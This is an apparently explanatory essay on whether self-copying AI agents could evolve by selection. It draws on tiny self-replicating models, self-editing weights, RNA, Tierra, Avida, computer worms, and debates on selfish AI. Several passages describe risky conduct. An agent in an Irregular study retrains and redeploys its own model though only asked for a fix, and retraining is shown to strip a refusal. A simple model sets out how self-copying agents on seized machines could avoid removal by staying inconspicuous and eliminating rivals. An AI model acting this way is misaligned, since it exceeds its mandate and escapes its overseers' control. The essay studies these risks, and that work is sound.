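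The first genome was 1,791 characters long, and its copy fidelity held at 70–75% over three generations. In one fatal error, a model saved its child as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", and the box couldn't find it. Hintze added comments, which Python ignores, to check whether harmless errors pass to descendants. In one descendant, the word "ever" turned into "evs.". All 20 of its children had the misspelling, as did all 20 children of one of them.

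Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this genome as a coding assistant. Hintze then asked other models to write one. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights. None of the 18 compressed models he ran locally succeeded. Most of the larger models had only one conversation with up to five attempts, so a failure doesn't show that the model couldn't write one.

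### Selection for accurate copying

To see whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze needed one that copied itself badly and could improve in small steps. He gave it 48 "genes", short lines of arithmetic that together set the child's size and how it trains. Breaking a line shifts a setting slightly without stopping the program. The ancestor learned so slowly that only about 5.5% of its children were exact copies.

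Each of the 100 models in the population had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. It used part of this for its own training and 1 trillion for each child. The ancestor's training took 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 children. The box pooled all the children and drew 100 at random to form the next generation. A broken child could be drawn, but it produced no children.

Over 16 generations, average copy fidelity rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations account for the change. Each deleted a line break and so fused two genes into a line that the program couldn't read and skipped. Losing the first pair made the model slightly wider, and losing the second raised its learning rate. All 88 working models in the last generation carried both mutations. These are the counts for the ancestor and for the first model with each new mutation:

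| Model | Children | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation spread even though it increased the resources needed for training and left its carrier with three fewer children. Nearly all the gain in fitness came from making better copies, since the total number of children hardly changed.

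The population came close to extinction before it improved. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked. This was a single run, and a memory failure had left 39 of the first 100 models without offspring, so the result doesn't show how often such a population would survive.

An earlier population did die out, in an experiment where Hintze chose parents in proportion to how little computation their training used. A mutant with ruined genes barely trained at all, so it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its children couldn't reproduce, and the population ended in generation 18. A sterile agent couldn't take over an open environment this way, because it would leave no descendants. Breeders could make this mistake if they reward something easier to measure than working offspring.

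### What selection ignores

Hintze also followed three lineages for longer, keeping one model at a time. At each step, the best child replaced its parent, even if the child was worse.

The first lineage carried an abridged version of *Moxon's Master*, Ambrose Bierce's story about a chess-playing machine that kills its inventor. Selection favored accurate copying that used little computation, regardless of the story's content. The computation needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion operations to 2.6 billion. As the lineage became far better at copying, it became a worse language model. It lost its attention layer, the part that relates each word to earlier ones. It only had to recite one fixed text, so storing which character belonged in each position was enough.

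The story lost its title, words such as "answer" lost letters, and the text shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Hintze describes this as drift. Some of the change may have been selection, though, because a shorter story takes fewer resources to copy.

The second lineage carried 100 questions and answers, such as the capital of France. The same pressure favored copying accurately and efficiently, but no useful mutation arose, and only one of the 601 children tested trained into a different model. After 300 steps, 26 of the questions and answers contained errors, and the model answered 84 correctly.

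The third lineage had to evolve a controller for a simple game where an agent catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The agent has a blind spot, so it needs memory to tell the two sizes apart. The lineage varied the 64 letters that encoded the controller, changing about four per child, and copied most of the rest accurately. Its score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1 in 107 steps, which took 75 minutes on one graphics chip. An ordinary search program without a language model improved about as fast.

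Only the game score counted in this lineage, and other parts got worse. An early mutation doubled the resources needed to make most copies. A later one damaged the mechanism that varied the controller, so the mechanism could no longer write three of its twelve letters.

Chance has an unusually large effect in these experiments because every lineage passes through a single parent at each step. In a large population, unselected traits would probably decay more slowly. They also decay only if copying introduces errors, so an agent that copied its files exactly would keep abilities it never used for as long as the lineage lasted.

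### Why mutating the weights failed

Copying weights takes much less compute than training a new model every generation, so Hintze tried adding mutations to the copies. The parent model generates a program that copies the parent's weights, changes a few at random in the copy and saves the result as the child. The program also contains a controller for the block game, and fitness depends on the controller's score.

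Each model had 10,761 weights. At the highest of four mutation rates, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, so a typical copy had about one changed weight. Hintze ran 100 populations at each rate for up to 5,000 generations. On average, the working models improved only from 50% correct to between 57% and 60%, and no population came close to producing a perfect controller.

Most populations at the highest mutation rate died out. The code needed for copying takes up 1,430 of the program's 2,030 characters, so most mutations to the program changed that code. Harmful changes accumulated faster than selection could remove them, a process biologists call mutational meltdown.

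Twelve other populations at that rate stopped mutating. Nearly all their working models had come to write "#0" partway through the line of code that mutates the weights, a change that arose independently in all twelve populations. Python treats everything after a # as a comment, so the program skipped the mutation and made an exact copy.

Exact copying has an immediate advantage. Suppose one in five copies of a mutating model is broken, while a non-mutating rival makes no broken copies. The rival then multiplies 1.25 times as fast per generation, and would grow from 1% of the population to a majority in about 21 generations. The mutating model loses copies every generation and can keep up only if it finds enough improvements, which are rare. In Hintze's populations, handling one more block correctly raised fitness by 20%, which is just enough to offset breaking one copy in six.

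Selection lowers mutation rates in living things too, but not to zero, because greater accuracy takes more time and energy and because genetic drift overwhelms very small advantages. Software has no such limit, since an exact copy of a file is also the easiest kind to make.

Hintze tried to prevent freezing by giving zero fitness to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations under this rule died out. The rule was severe because at the lowest mutation rate, about 97% of children would have no changed weights.

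These results may not carry over to large models. Quantization slightly alters nearly every weight in a model and usually leaves it working, so a large model might survive random changes that would break one with 10,761 weights. The experiment also changed the copying code and the controller together. The third of the long lineages adapted because it mostly varied the controller alone, and a better design might similarly vary a model's weights without changing its copying code. Hintze leaves that possibility open but thinks self-copying models are unlikely to evolve through random changes to their weights.

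### Teaching a real model's child

The tiny models had learned almost nothing except their own genomes. Hintze also tested a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights. It was trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text, far too much to write into a genome, so its child had to learn from the parent.

The parent generates text, and the child, a new model with random weights, is trained on it to match the parent's probability for each next token. The child is also trained to recite the genome. Qwen3-0.6B-Base is too small to write a working genome, so Hintze first fine-tuned it to recite one. The smallest model that wrote its own working genome was 45 times larger.

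After about a billion tokens of training, most of the genomes the child produced worked, but after 2 billion it had regained only about a third of its parent's margin over guessing on seven benchmarks. For example, if a parent scored 55% on a test where guessing gets 25%, such a child would score about 35%. The child kept more of the facts its parent was most confident about, and it matched its parent least on text unlike the parent's own output.

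Making this child took two days on an H200 data-centre chip or three days on a consumer graphics card. Renting an H200 for two days costs $100 to $200. Training 100 better children on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer card.

More training may not bring the child up to its parent's level. The best-fitting curve levels off when the child has 41% of its parent's margin, but a straight line fits about as well, so this prediction is weak. Hintze measured only the first generation. If every child regained 41% of its own parent's margin, grandchildren would have 17% of the original margin and great-grandchildren 7%. This loss is a strongly negative transmission term in the Price equation, and selection would have to outweigh it before the population could become more capable. An agent that can make an exact copy in under an hour, as Qwen3.6-27B did in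 Palisade's chain, has no obvious reason to reproduce by training a child instead.

### Agents that retrain themselves

The fifth method, copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy, would avoid most of these losses, but Hintze didn't test it. He calls it "Lamarckian self-modification", after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life, and doesn't count it as Darwinian evolution.

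Whether mutations are random matters less for selection, because the Price equation doesn't require them to be. If a hundred copies fine-tuned themselves on different texts and some then spread faster, the descendants of those copies would become more common.

A coding agent carried out one part of this process in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 study by the AI security company Irregular. The same open-weight model ran both the agent and the application it had to maintain. The application was meant to translate ordinary requests into "kelp", a query language invented for the experiment, but it initially got every test query wrong.

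Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The request didn't mention training or replacing the model. The agent identified the shared model as the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. The retrained model then ran the application and all future instances of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning if they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely if the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiment provided training tools and a way to deploy the result. An agent on a hijacked television box would probably have neither the tools nor the memory for training.

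Retraining can also pass on changes unrelated to the repair. Irregular showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source, and that retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned. Every service and agent that used the model received these changes. If a repair helped a lineage spread, a lost refusal could spread with it even if it gave no advantage of its own, which biologists call hitchhiking.

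This was still not evolution by natural selection, because the new model replaced the old one and nothing competed with it.

### Testing a change before copying it

Random mutation is wasteful partly because broken copies take places that working copies could have had. An agent could avoid much of this waste by testing a change before copying itself.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let an open model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights without any training. The model had practice maths problems with graded answers and could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes eight sessions with an outside check before submission, in which the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy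 on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

When a model withdraws a bad edit, it loses computing time but doesn't produce a broken copy. In the earlier example, where one copy in five was broken, a model that caught all its bad changes would lose most of its disadvantage against an exact copier. It could then keep changing and still compete, as long as the improvements outweighed the resources spent on testing.

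Each session started from the original weights, however, so the study doesn't show that one gain can build on another. The Rio Times reports that three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves, and says it found no independent replication. The tests covered only mathematics, and an edit that helps with maths problems might damage something the model didn't check.

A stronger model could also edit a weaker one. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes researchers' claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a known bug in a small language model by changing its weights directly, which the article compares to genetic engineering. The models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than itself, so the result doesn't show that it could redesign its own successor. But an agent running on a large model could, in principle, adjust the small models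 it installed elsewhere.

### Notes, prompts and code

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improvement as a change an agent makes to its own model or the harness around it. Changing the harness is usually easier than changing the weights.

Ordinary use can produce such changes. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* describes a system that turns a failed task into a short rule, such as making a backup before a destructive file operation, and adds it to the agent's instructions. On a test of 934 questions, these rules alone raised one model's accuracy by up to 32% relative to its starting level. The system can also fine-tune an adapter while the user is away, so a copy could inherit changes to both the instructions and the adapter.

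A small improvement could decide whether a lineage survives. An agent that makes ten attempts to copy itself, each with a 6% chance of success, leaves 0.6 copies on average, too few to keep its lineage going. If it writes a note about a common installation error and this raises the success rate to 12%, it leaves 1.2 copies on average, and its descendants can multiply if they inherit the note. This is plausible because in Zhou and Freeman's experiment, notes from earlier copies helped later ones install models.

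An agent can rewrite its code as well as its notes. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes one that works on its entire Python codebase without a separate program directing the improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine generates variants of its own code, tests them and archives the successful ones, which it uses to make further variants. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes a successor that can also rewrite the part that generates the variants. The successor's score on a coding benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, and it continued to improve on a training measure over 100 rounds.

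These results are better evidence of cumulative change than the weight edits, since later variants build on earlier ones. But this is breeding, because the researchers chose the tests and an archive preserves the successful versions. A self-copying agent in an open environment would have to evaluate its own changes, and it might not detect a harmful new rule until several copies had failed.

Wen (2026) concludes in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, that systems can retain useful changes, but that nobody has established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Evolution would only require some copies to make small, lasting changes that affect how well they spread.

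Notes can also move between lineages. An agent can read a note that an unrelated agent left on a shared machine and gain a useful trait it did not inherit. A good technique could spread faster this way, but sharing would also reduce the differences between lineages that selection acts on.

### Variants that people release

Self-copying agents might not need to produce variation themselves. Whoever launches them can release new versions, and Hugging Face already offers a huge supply of modified models. Some agents in Palisade's test downloaded Qwen from the site. A future agent could similarly download a newer or better model for each copy and pass on its own instructions and notes. The copy would inherit its harness from the agent and its weights from a lineage that human developers built.

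This would connect the two settings. People would create the variation for their own reasons, and the agents would spread the versions that helped them copy themselves. It would also avoid the problem in Hintze's mutating populations, because developers usually check that a model works before they publish it.

New releases would keep giving selection more types to sort. In the opening example, the faster type started at one in a thousand and took about 120 days to become as common as the slower one. If people released an even faster type every month, several would be spreading at once, and a new type might stop being the fastest before it became common. The population would keep improving, but only as fast as people supplied better versions. If the releases stopped and the agents made no lasting changes of their own, selection would only sort the types already there.

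## Which traits help a self-copying program persist?

Nobody has yet documented an AI agent sustaining itself outside a test, so there is no population of agents to study for successful traits. But biologists have grown self-copying molecules in test tubes, researchers have run self-copying programs in simulated computers, and computer worms have spread across real networks for decades. In these cases, which traits succeeded depended mainly on what the environment already provided and what removed the copies.

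### RNA in a test tube

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. It stores its genes in a strand of RNA, which an enzyme called a replicase copies. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put this RNA in a tube with ready-made replicase and the raw materials for new strands. After 20 minutes they used a little of the mixture to start a fresh tube, and they made 74 such transfers. Along the way they cut the time in each tube to 5 minutes, which favoured the strands that finished copying first.

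After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the end, the strands had lost 83% of their length and all the virus's genes, including the one for the replicase, which was useless because the researchers supplied that enzyme. RNA accumulated 2.6 times as fast as at the beginning, and because the strands were shorter, the number of new strands grew about 15 times as fast.

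Other conditions favoured other traits. *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) describes a strand, selected while one raw material was scarce, that grew 56% faster under the shortage than an earlier, fast-growing variant. Another strand, selected with an inhibitor present, doubled in 2.0 minutes, compared with 4.1 for its ancestor. Neither strand's length changed much.

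The RNA also kept its length when it had to encode its own replicase. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* (Ichihashi and Yomo, 2016) describes experiments in which the tube also contained the machinery for turning genes into proteins. In an open mixture, copying faded away within 17 rounds because strands with a broken replicase gene could use enzyme made from intact ones. The researchers then divided the mixture into tiny droplets, where a strand with a broken gene usually had no access to another strand's enzyme. After 128 rounds, the RNA was almost as long as at the start and still had a working gene. Short parasitic strands can appear spontaneously even in droplets, as *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* reports, but they can take over only the droplets they reach.

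For an AI agent, the counterpart of the replicase is the ability to get a copy running on another machine. In Anthropic's test on simulated Android devices, GLM-5.2 handled the installation from a separate server, so the model it installed could be small. An agent that has to install its own copies must stay large enough to do so.

### Parasites in Tierra

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the ecologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for about 60,000 instructions. He started it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Its descendants took turns on the processor, and random changes to their instructions made them vary. Whenever programs filled 80% of the memory, the system deleted some, mostly old ones and ones that made errors. Programs could run one another's code but could not overwrite it.

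This last rule made parasites possible. One mutation caused a program to miscalculate its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. In a memory that favoured short programs, the parasites multiplied until hosts became scarce. The parasites then declined, and the hosts recovered.

Programs of 79 instructions that resisted this parasite sometimes dominated the memory for long periods, but a 51-instruction parasite later got around their resistance. When a parasite ran the copying code of certain other programs, its processor ended up copying those programs instead, and the parasites died out. The survivors gave rise to programs that were 24% shorter than the ancestor and could copy themselves only beside others of their kind. Then 27-instruction cheats appeared among them and captured the processor as it passed from one neighbour to the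 next.

Parasites can preserve diversity among their hosts. Ray started one community with hosts of 20 sizes, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he added a parasite to the same community, 15 sizes survived.

Tierra's rule for sharing out processor time determined whether selection favoured short programs. If every program got the same amount, short ones had the advantage, and the shortest reached 22 instructions. It could copy itself in 146 processor steps, while the ancestor took 839. If programs got time in proportion to their length, small size brought no automatic advantage. Programs under this rule stayed near 80 instructions long for at least 178 million steps, then abruptly shifted to between 400 and 800. In one run where the rule favoured large programs, they grew beyond 23,000 instructions. A large AI model's prospects would similarly depend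 on whether it could get the extra computing power it needs without having to settle for fewer copies.

### Rewards for work in Avida

Avida, a similar system that researchers at Caltech began in 1993, added extra processor time for programs that perform certain calculations besides copying themselves. A program can therefore persist with extra instructions if they gain it more processor time than they take to copy.

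In a 2003 Avida experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, programs received processor time for performing logic operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest operation, testing whether two inputs match, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It evolved in none of 50 when the researchers rewarded only that operation, so selection needed rewards for easier operations to produce it. Because the researchers chose the rewards, the experiment shows that selection can favour the ability to gain resources, but not which abilities a real market would pay for.

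### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a human-written replicator. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with 131,072 random strings of 64 characters, and did not score the strings or reward copying. In each round, the computer joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could rewrite either half, and then separated the halves.

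Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. They arose about as often without random mutation, so the main cause was programs rewriting themselves and each other. Luck also affected whether an existing replicator spread. When the researchers added one working replicator to a soup of random programs, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. A neighbour's code could easily destroy the first copy.

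The first replicator to succeed did not always last. In one run that the researchers traced in detail, an early replicator could not tolerate zeros in the strings. Zeros spread through the soup, and another family of replicators took over. This resembles the RNA that adapted to an inhibitor, except that here conditions changed after the first replicator had spread.

Another version of the experiment used one long strip of code, with execution starting at random positions. The replicators that emerged typically had a long stretch that did nothing, followed by a short working part. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the padding helped because a program that started in the middle of the working part would usually hit an error. The padding also meant that fewer copies fit on the strip, but extra length can still help a program persist if it makes copying more reliable.

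In one very simple programming language, no replicators arose by accident, although hand-written ones spread readily. A self-copying AI agent would probably resemble the hand-written case, since a person could start it with a single prompt. If so, what happens to replicators after they appear matters much more than how easily they arise by accident.

### Computer worms

Worms are programs that copy themselves between computers over a network. The first, Creeper, appeared in 1971, and programmers soon wrote another program to delete it. Some later worms spread quickly partly because they were small. Slammer, released in January 2003, was 376 bytes long, and David Moore and colleagues estimated that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable servers within ten minutes. It also clogged networks so badly that administrators noticed almost at once and began blocking it.

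Human authors made nearly all the changes in malware over this period. Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) says that, as far as anyone knew, people had engineered every new virus. Many programs automatically changed how their code looked from copy to copy, but the code still did the same thing.

A few exceptions arose by accident. Random damage to a virus called CIH produced a working variant that most security scanners missed. Among viruses that spread through documents, an error in Microsoft Word produced thousands of variants, some of which could still copy themselves. Selection could act on these changes because later copies inherited them and they could affect survival, but none of them gave a virus a new ability.

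If a scanner detects one version of a virus but misses another that differs only in appearance, the missed version will leave more copies. Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that changes in appearance don't affect a virus's reproductive success, which therefore seems too strong. Their argument works better for security software that detects programs by their behavior, because a new appearance then gives no protection.

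A more basic obstacle to evolution is that almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code. Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate such changes, and he thought computer viruses and worms were unlikely to evolve because they lack this tolerance. Language models could reduce this obstacle, since an agent can write a change that works and test it before copying itself.

*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) compares 25 years of malware with ecological succession, in which one community of species replaces another, as when shrubs and then trees take over an abandoned field. The comparison may describe the sequence well, but malware writers could produce the same sequence without any copying errors, by studying earlier malware and responding to new defences.

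### Mirai

Mirai, a self-copying program, spread in 2016 through internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers, which its operators used to flood websites with traffic. One of its creators published the source code that autumn. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak in 2017 and estimated that it peaked at about 600,000 devices.

Other people modified Mirai's code and launched their own versions, which competed for the same vulnerable devices. Mirai shut down rival malware on the machines it infected, so one version couldn't use a device that another held. People created the variation, as they do for model derivatives on Hugging Face, but a version could spread to another device without anyone choosing it.

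A variant could also spread widely because its operator was unusually persistent or started with more machines, so the number of infected devices doesn't measure how much selection favoured its code.

Attracting attention made it harder for a Mirai variant to spread. In November 2016, one variant's attempts to spread disrupted the internet connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers, and the company quickly issued an update. But because Mirai's source code had been published, other people's variants continued to spread after three men pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating the original. If someone released a working self-copying AI agent with its harness, arresting that person might do equally little to stop it.

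### How much to take from a host

Slammer was conspicuous because it sent so much traffic. The Morris worm of 1988 infected the same machines repeatedly, and the accumulated copies slowed them down until administrators noticed. Using more of a machine can help a program spread faster, but it also gives the owner more reason to remove it. Biologists study the same trade-off in parasites that harm their hosts.

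Suppose an agent's resource use is a, measured so that a is also the daily rate at which owners remove the agent because of it. Other losses, such as routine updates and broken hardware, remove it at a rate of 0.1 a day. The agent then lasts 1/(a + 0.1) days on average. If it makes √a new copies a day, the number it makes before removal is:

**lifetime spread = √a / (a + 0.1)**

| Resource use (a) | Copies per day | Average survival | Lifetime spread |
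|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.16 | 8 days | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 5 days | 1.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 2 days | 1.26 |

An agent leaves the most copies when it uses an intermediate amount of resources. One that uses four times the optimum leaves as few copies as one that uses a quarter of it.

This curve assumes that the rate of copying grows with the square root of resource use, so quadrupling resource use only doubles the rate. If the rate were instead proportional to resource use, lifetime spread would be a/(a + 0.1), which keeps rising as a increases, and selection would always favour taking more. Nobody has measured which curve fits AI agents. Extra computing power might speed up copying very little for an agent that has trouble finding suitable machines.

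If defenders raised the other losses from 0.1 to 0.4 a day, perhaps by wiping machines more often, the best value of a would also rise to 0.4, because an agent gains little from restraint when it will soon lose the machine anyway. But even at that value, the agent would leave only 0.79 copies, so the population would die out. In this model, routine wiping is therefore worth doing even though it favours greedier agents.

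The optimum also depends on how many machines are still free. Early in an outbreak, copying quickly is valuable because the new copies soon make copies of their own. With other losses at 0.1 per day, a population grows fastest at a = 0.25, doubling every 4.6 days compared with 6.0 days at a = 0.1. Once free machines become scarce, the agent with the larger lifetime spread has the advantage. Selection might therefore favour conspicuous agents early in an outbreak and quieter ones later.

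Restraint can also fail when several agents share a machine. If one uses so many resources that the owner wipes the machine, the others are deleted too, however little they used. Removing rivals, as Mirai did, protects an agent from this and leaves it more resources.

### Three environments for AI agents

An agent that breaks into machines has to avoid removal by their owners. One that rents machines has to earn more than its rent, but the host will gladly keep it as long as it pays. An agent could also spread if people find it useful and let it install itself.

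In the table, "observed" means another kind of replicator has shown the advantage under roughly similar conditions, and "inferred" means the entry is based only on reasoning.

| Trait | Seized machines | Computing bought with earnings | Hosts who choose the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small size | Favoured if the agent can still copy itself (observed: RNA, Tierra) | Favoured if it saves more rent than it loses in income (inferred) | Favoured on personal devices (inferred) |
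| Low visibility | Favoured (observed: virus variants that scanners missed) | Mostly a handicap, since customers have to find the agent (inferred) | A handicap, since people have to find and trust it (inferred) |
| Earning power | Little effect unless it pays for more machines (inferred) | Strongly favoured (observed: Avida) | Favoured if the host gets a share (inferred) |
| Usefulness to the host | May delay removal (inferred) | Little effect beyond paying rent (inferred) | Strongly favoured (inferred) |
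| Accurate copying | Favoured (inferred) | Favoured (observed: tiny language models with a fixed computing budget) | Favoured, since people expect the copy to work as the original did (inferred) |
| Removal of rivals | Favoured (observed: Mirai) | Little use on a machine the agent rents alone (inferred) | Risky, since the host may want the other software (inferred) |

The entry on accurate copying is based on observations of Hintze's population of tiny models. Those observations cover errors that break a copy, not deliberate changes that an agent has tested.

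Only the column for seized machines has much support from replicators in the wild, because computer worms have spread on such machines for decades. The evidence on earnings comes from simulations in which researchers decided what to pay for. Invited agents have no close precedent. Open-weight models also spread because people choose them, but the models don't install themselves.

### Large models or small ones?

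On seized machines, the smallest model that can complete a copy is likely to spread most. Suppose a large model can run on 1 in every 1,000 machines it finds and copies itself in 30% of its attempts there, while a small model can run on 100 in every 1,000 but succeeds only 3% of the time. For every 1,000 machines found, the large model makes 0.3 copies and the small one makes 3. These numbers are invented, and the success rate of present small models on household devices may well be zero. Hintze points out that the size of current models would make covert spread easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms could change this.

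Data centres, by contrast, contain many machines that can run a large model. If they are also better protected, a more capable model might gain access where a small one fails. But if someone supplied working tools for every step, the small model would need less ability and could regain the advantage. In an extreme case, Hintze's story-carrying lineage came to need far fewer resources to copy in a world where it only had to copy itself.

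Small agents might also depend on large ones, as Tierra's parasites depended on their hosts. A few capable agents could install many small copies or answer their questions. The number of large agents they could reach would then limit the small ones. If defenders found and removed the large agents, the small ones might keep running for a while but stop spreading.

When agents buy their own computing, the ratio of income to rent matters more than size. If an agent has to save ten days' rent before it can start a copy, a small model that pays $24 a day and earns $30 would take 40 days to save the $240 it needs. A large model that pays $240 a day and earns $320 would save its $2,400 in 30 days, so it would spread faster even though it is ten times as expensive to run. If competition then cut all pay by 20%, the small model would only break even, while the large one could still make a copy every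 150 days.

This assumes that the large model can do work that the small one can't. If both sort the same invoices for the same $30 a day, the large model can't cover its rent. Large models would therefore do best where difficult work pays well, and small ones where the work is easy enough for both. As small models improved, they could take over more work, and large models would need harder jobs to survive.

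Where hosts choose which agents to run, agents of several sizes will probably persist. Someone who wants help with email on a laptop has good reason to prefer a small model that leaves room for other programs. A hospital that needs help with difficult cases might keep a large one on its own servers, despite its heavy use of the machines, if it is worth the expense. An agent whose harness works with different models could run a small one on the laptop and a large one at the hospital, so its lineage would not be limited to one size.

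## Does this selection favour selfish AI or obedient AI?

A derivative on Hugging Face spreads because people want it, whereas an agent that copies itself onto a hijacked machine harms the owner. Researchers disagree about which case is the better guide to how AI will evolve. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects competition to produce selfish AI even while people choose which systems spread. Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich think people will mostly get the traits they want, such as obedience, as long as they control which systems reproduce. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry agree that control of reproduction matters but doubt people can keep it.

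### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother is then ready to mate sooner and he has more cubs of his own. The definition is so broad that a perfectly obedient AI can be selfish. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, an AI that helps people build smarter but less understandable successors also counts as selfish, because people lose some control.

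Hendrycks argues that companies and governments adopt whatever AI performs best because those that hold back lose to their rivals. Once the AI has gone months without a mistake, they stop checking its work. They give it access to bank accounts and vaguer goals, such as running a whole marketing campaign. Hendrycks expects agents with looser rules to do better in this situation. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. It may seldom use the extra options, but it gains an advantage whenever breaking the law helps, and other companies copy what works.

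Agents also last longer if they are hard to switch off, gather resources, or merely seem useful. Once AIs design their own successors, people have less control over the next generation, and a generation might take minutes.

Hendrycks's argument relies mainly on two premises, that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. He supports the claim that selection will operate with the three standard conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. But a population can meet all three while its selfish variants leave fewer offspring than the rest, so these conditions don't determine whether selection favours selfishness. The argument therefore also depends on competition rewarding selfish agents even when the people choosing them would prefer something else.

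Hendrycks compares two chess programs as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself to play and became much stronger, but its decisions are harder to explain. The comparison shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that AlphaZero was selfish in any worrying sense, since it had nothing to gain by harming anyone.

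He also considers whether evolution might make AIs kind to people, as it led vampire bats to share blood with hungry companions. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and he expects people to have little to offer AIs that far surpass them. Kin selection, which favours helping relatives because they carry many of the same genes, would make AIs help other AIs. Groups that cooperate can beat groups that don't, but a group of AIs might do better without human members. He doesn't count on intelligence to make AIs moral either. A very capable AI might conclude that it should maximize pleasure, and then replace people with machines that feel more of it.

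The point about kin applies especially well to self-copying agents. Exact copies share every heritable trait, so an agent that helps its copies can make its type more common than rival types, even if helping harms the agent itself. The point about reciprocity is much weaker for now, because AI systems still depend on people for electricity, hardware and repairs.

### Who controls reproduction?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. They argue that the three conditions for natural selection hold for dog breeding as well as for wolves in the wild, but that the tendency towards selfishness comes from selection in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. According to them, Hendrycks sets this difference aside in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology.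 They agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection happens, but think it is crucial to which traits selection produces.

Boudry and Friederich use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals reproduce, whether small changes tend to have small effects, and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than accident. AI development is atypical in several ways. Engineers make large, planned changes, and companies borrow ideas from each other, which tangles the lines of descent. Most importantly for Boudry and Friederich, intelligent people decide what to keep.

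Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. People kill aggressive dogs or stop them breeding, so many breeds have become meek. Most house cats choose their own mates, which makes them only partly domesticated. Boudry and Friederich consider AI firmly domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. They think domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want lethal AI.

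Competition between breeders needn't make their products dangerous either. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI can go wrong in more ways than aircraft because it has far more uses, and that its makers understand much less about how it works inside. But plant breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genes, and their selection wasn't blind even though they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

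The comparison with airlines works best when the product's faults hurt the buyer. Passengers have a strong reason to avoid an airline that crashes, but a company may profit from using an AI that misleads other people. The market could then favour misleading AI unless the law makes the company pay for the harm.

Suppose an AI that cuts corners performs better, so users make 10% more copies of it than of an honest rival. In each generation, users also catch some of the dishonest copies and discard them. The dishonest type spreads if they discard less than about 9% of its copies and dies out if they discard more. At 5%, it multiplies 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 times as fast as the honest type, and at 15%, 0.935 times as fast. Selection can therefore favour either type, depending on how often people notice the misconduct and whether they mind.

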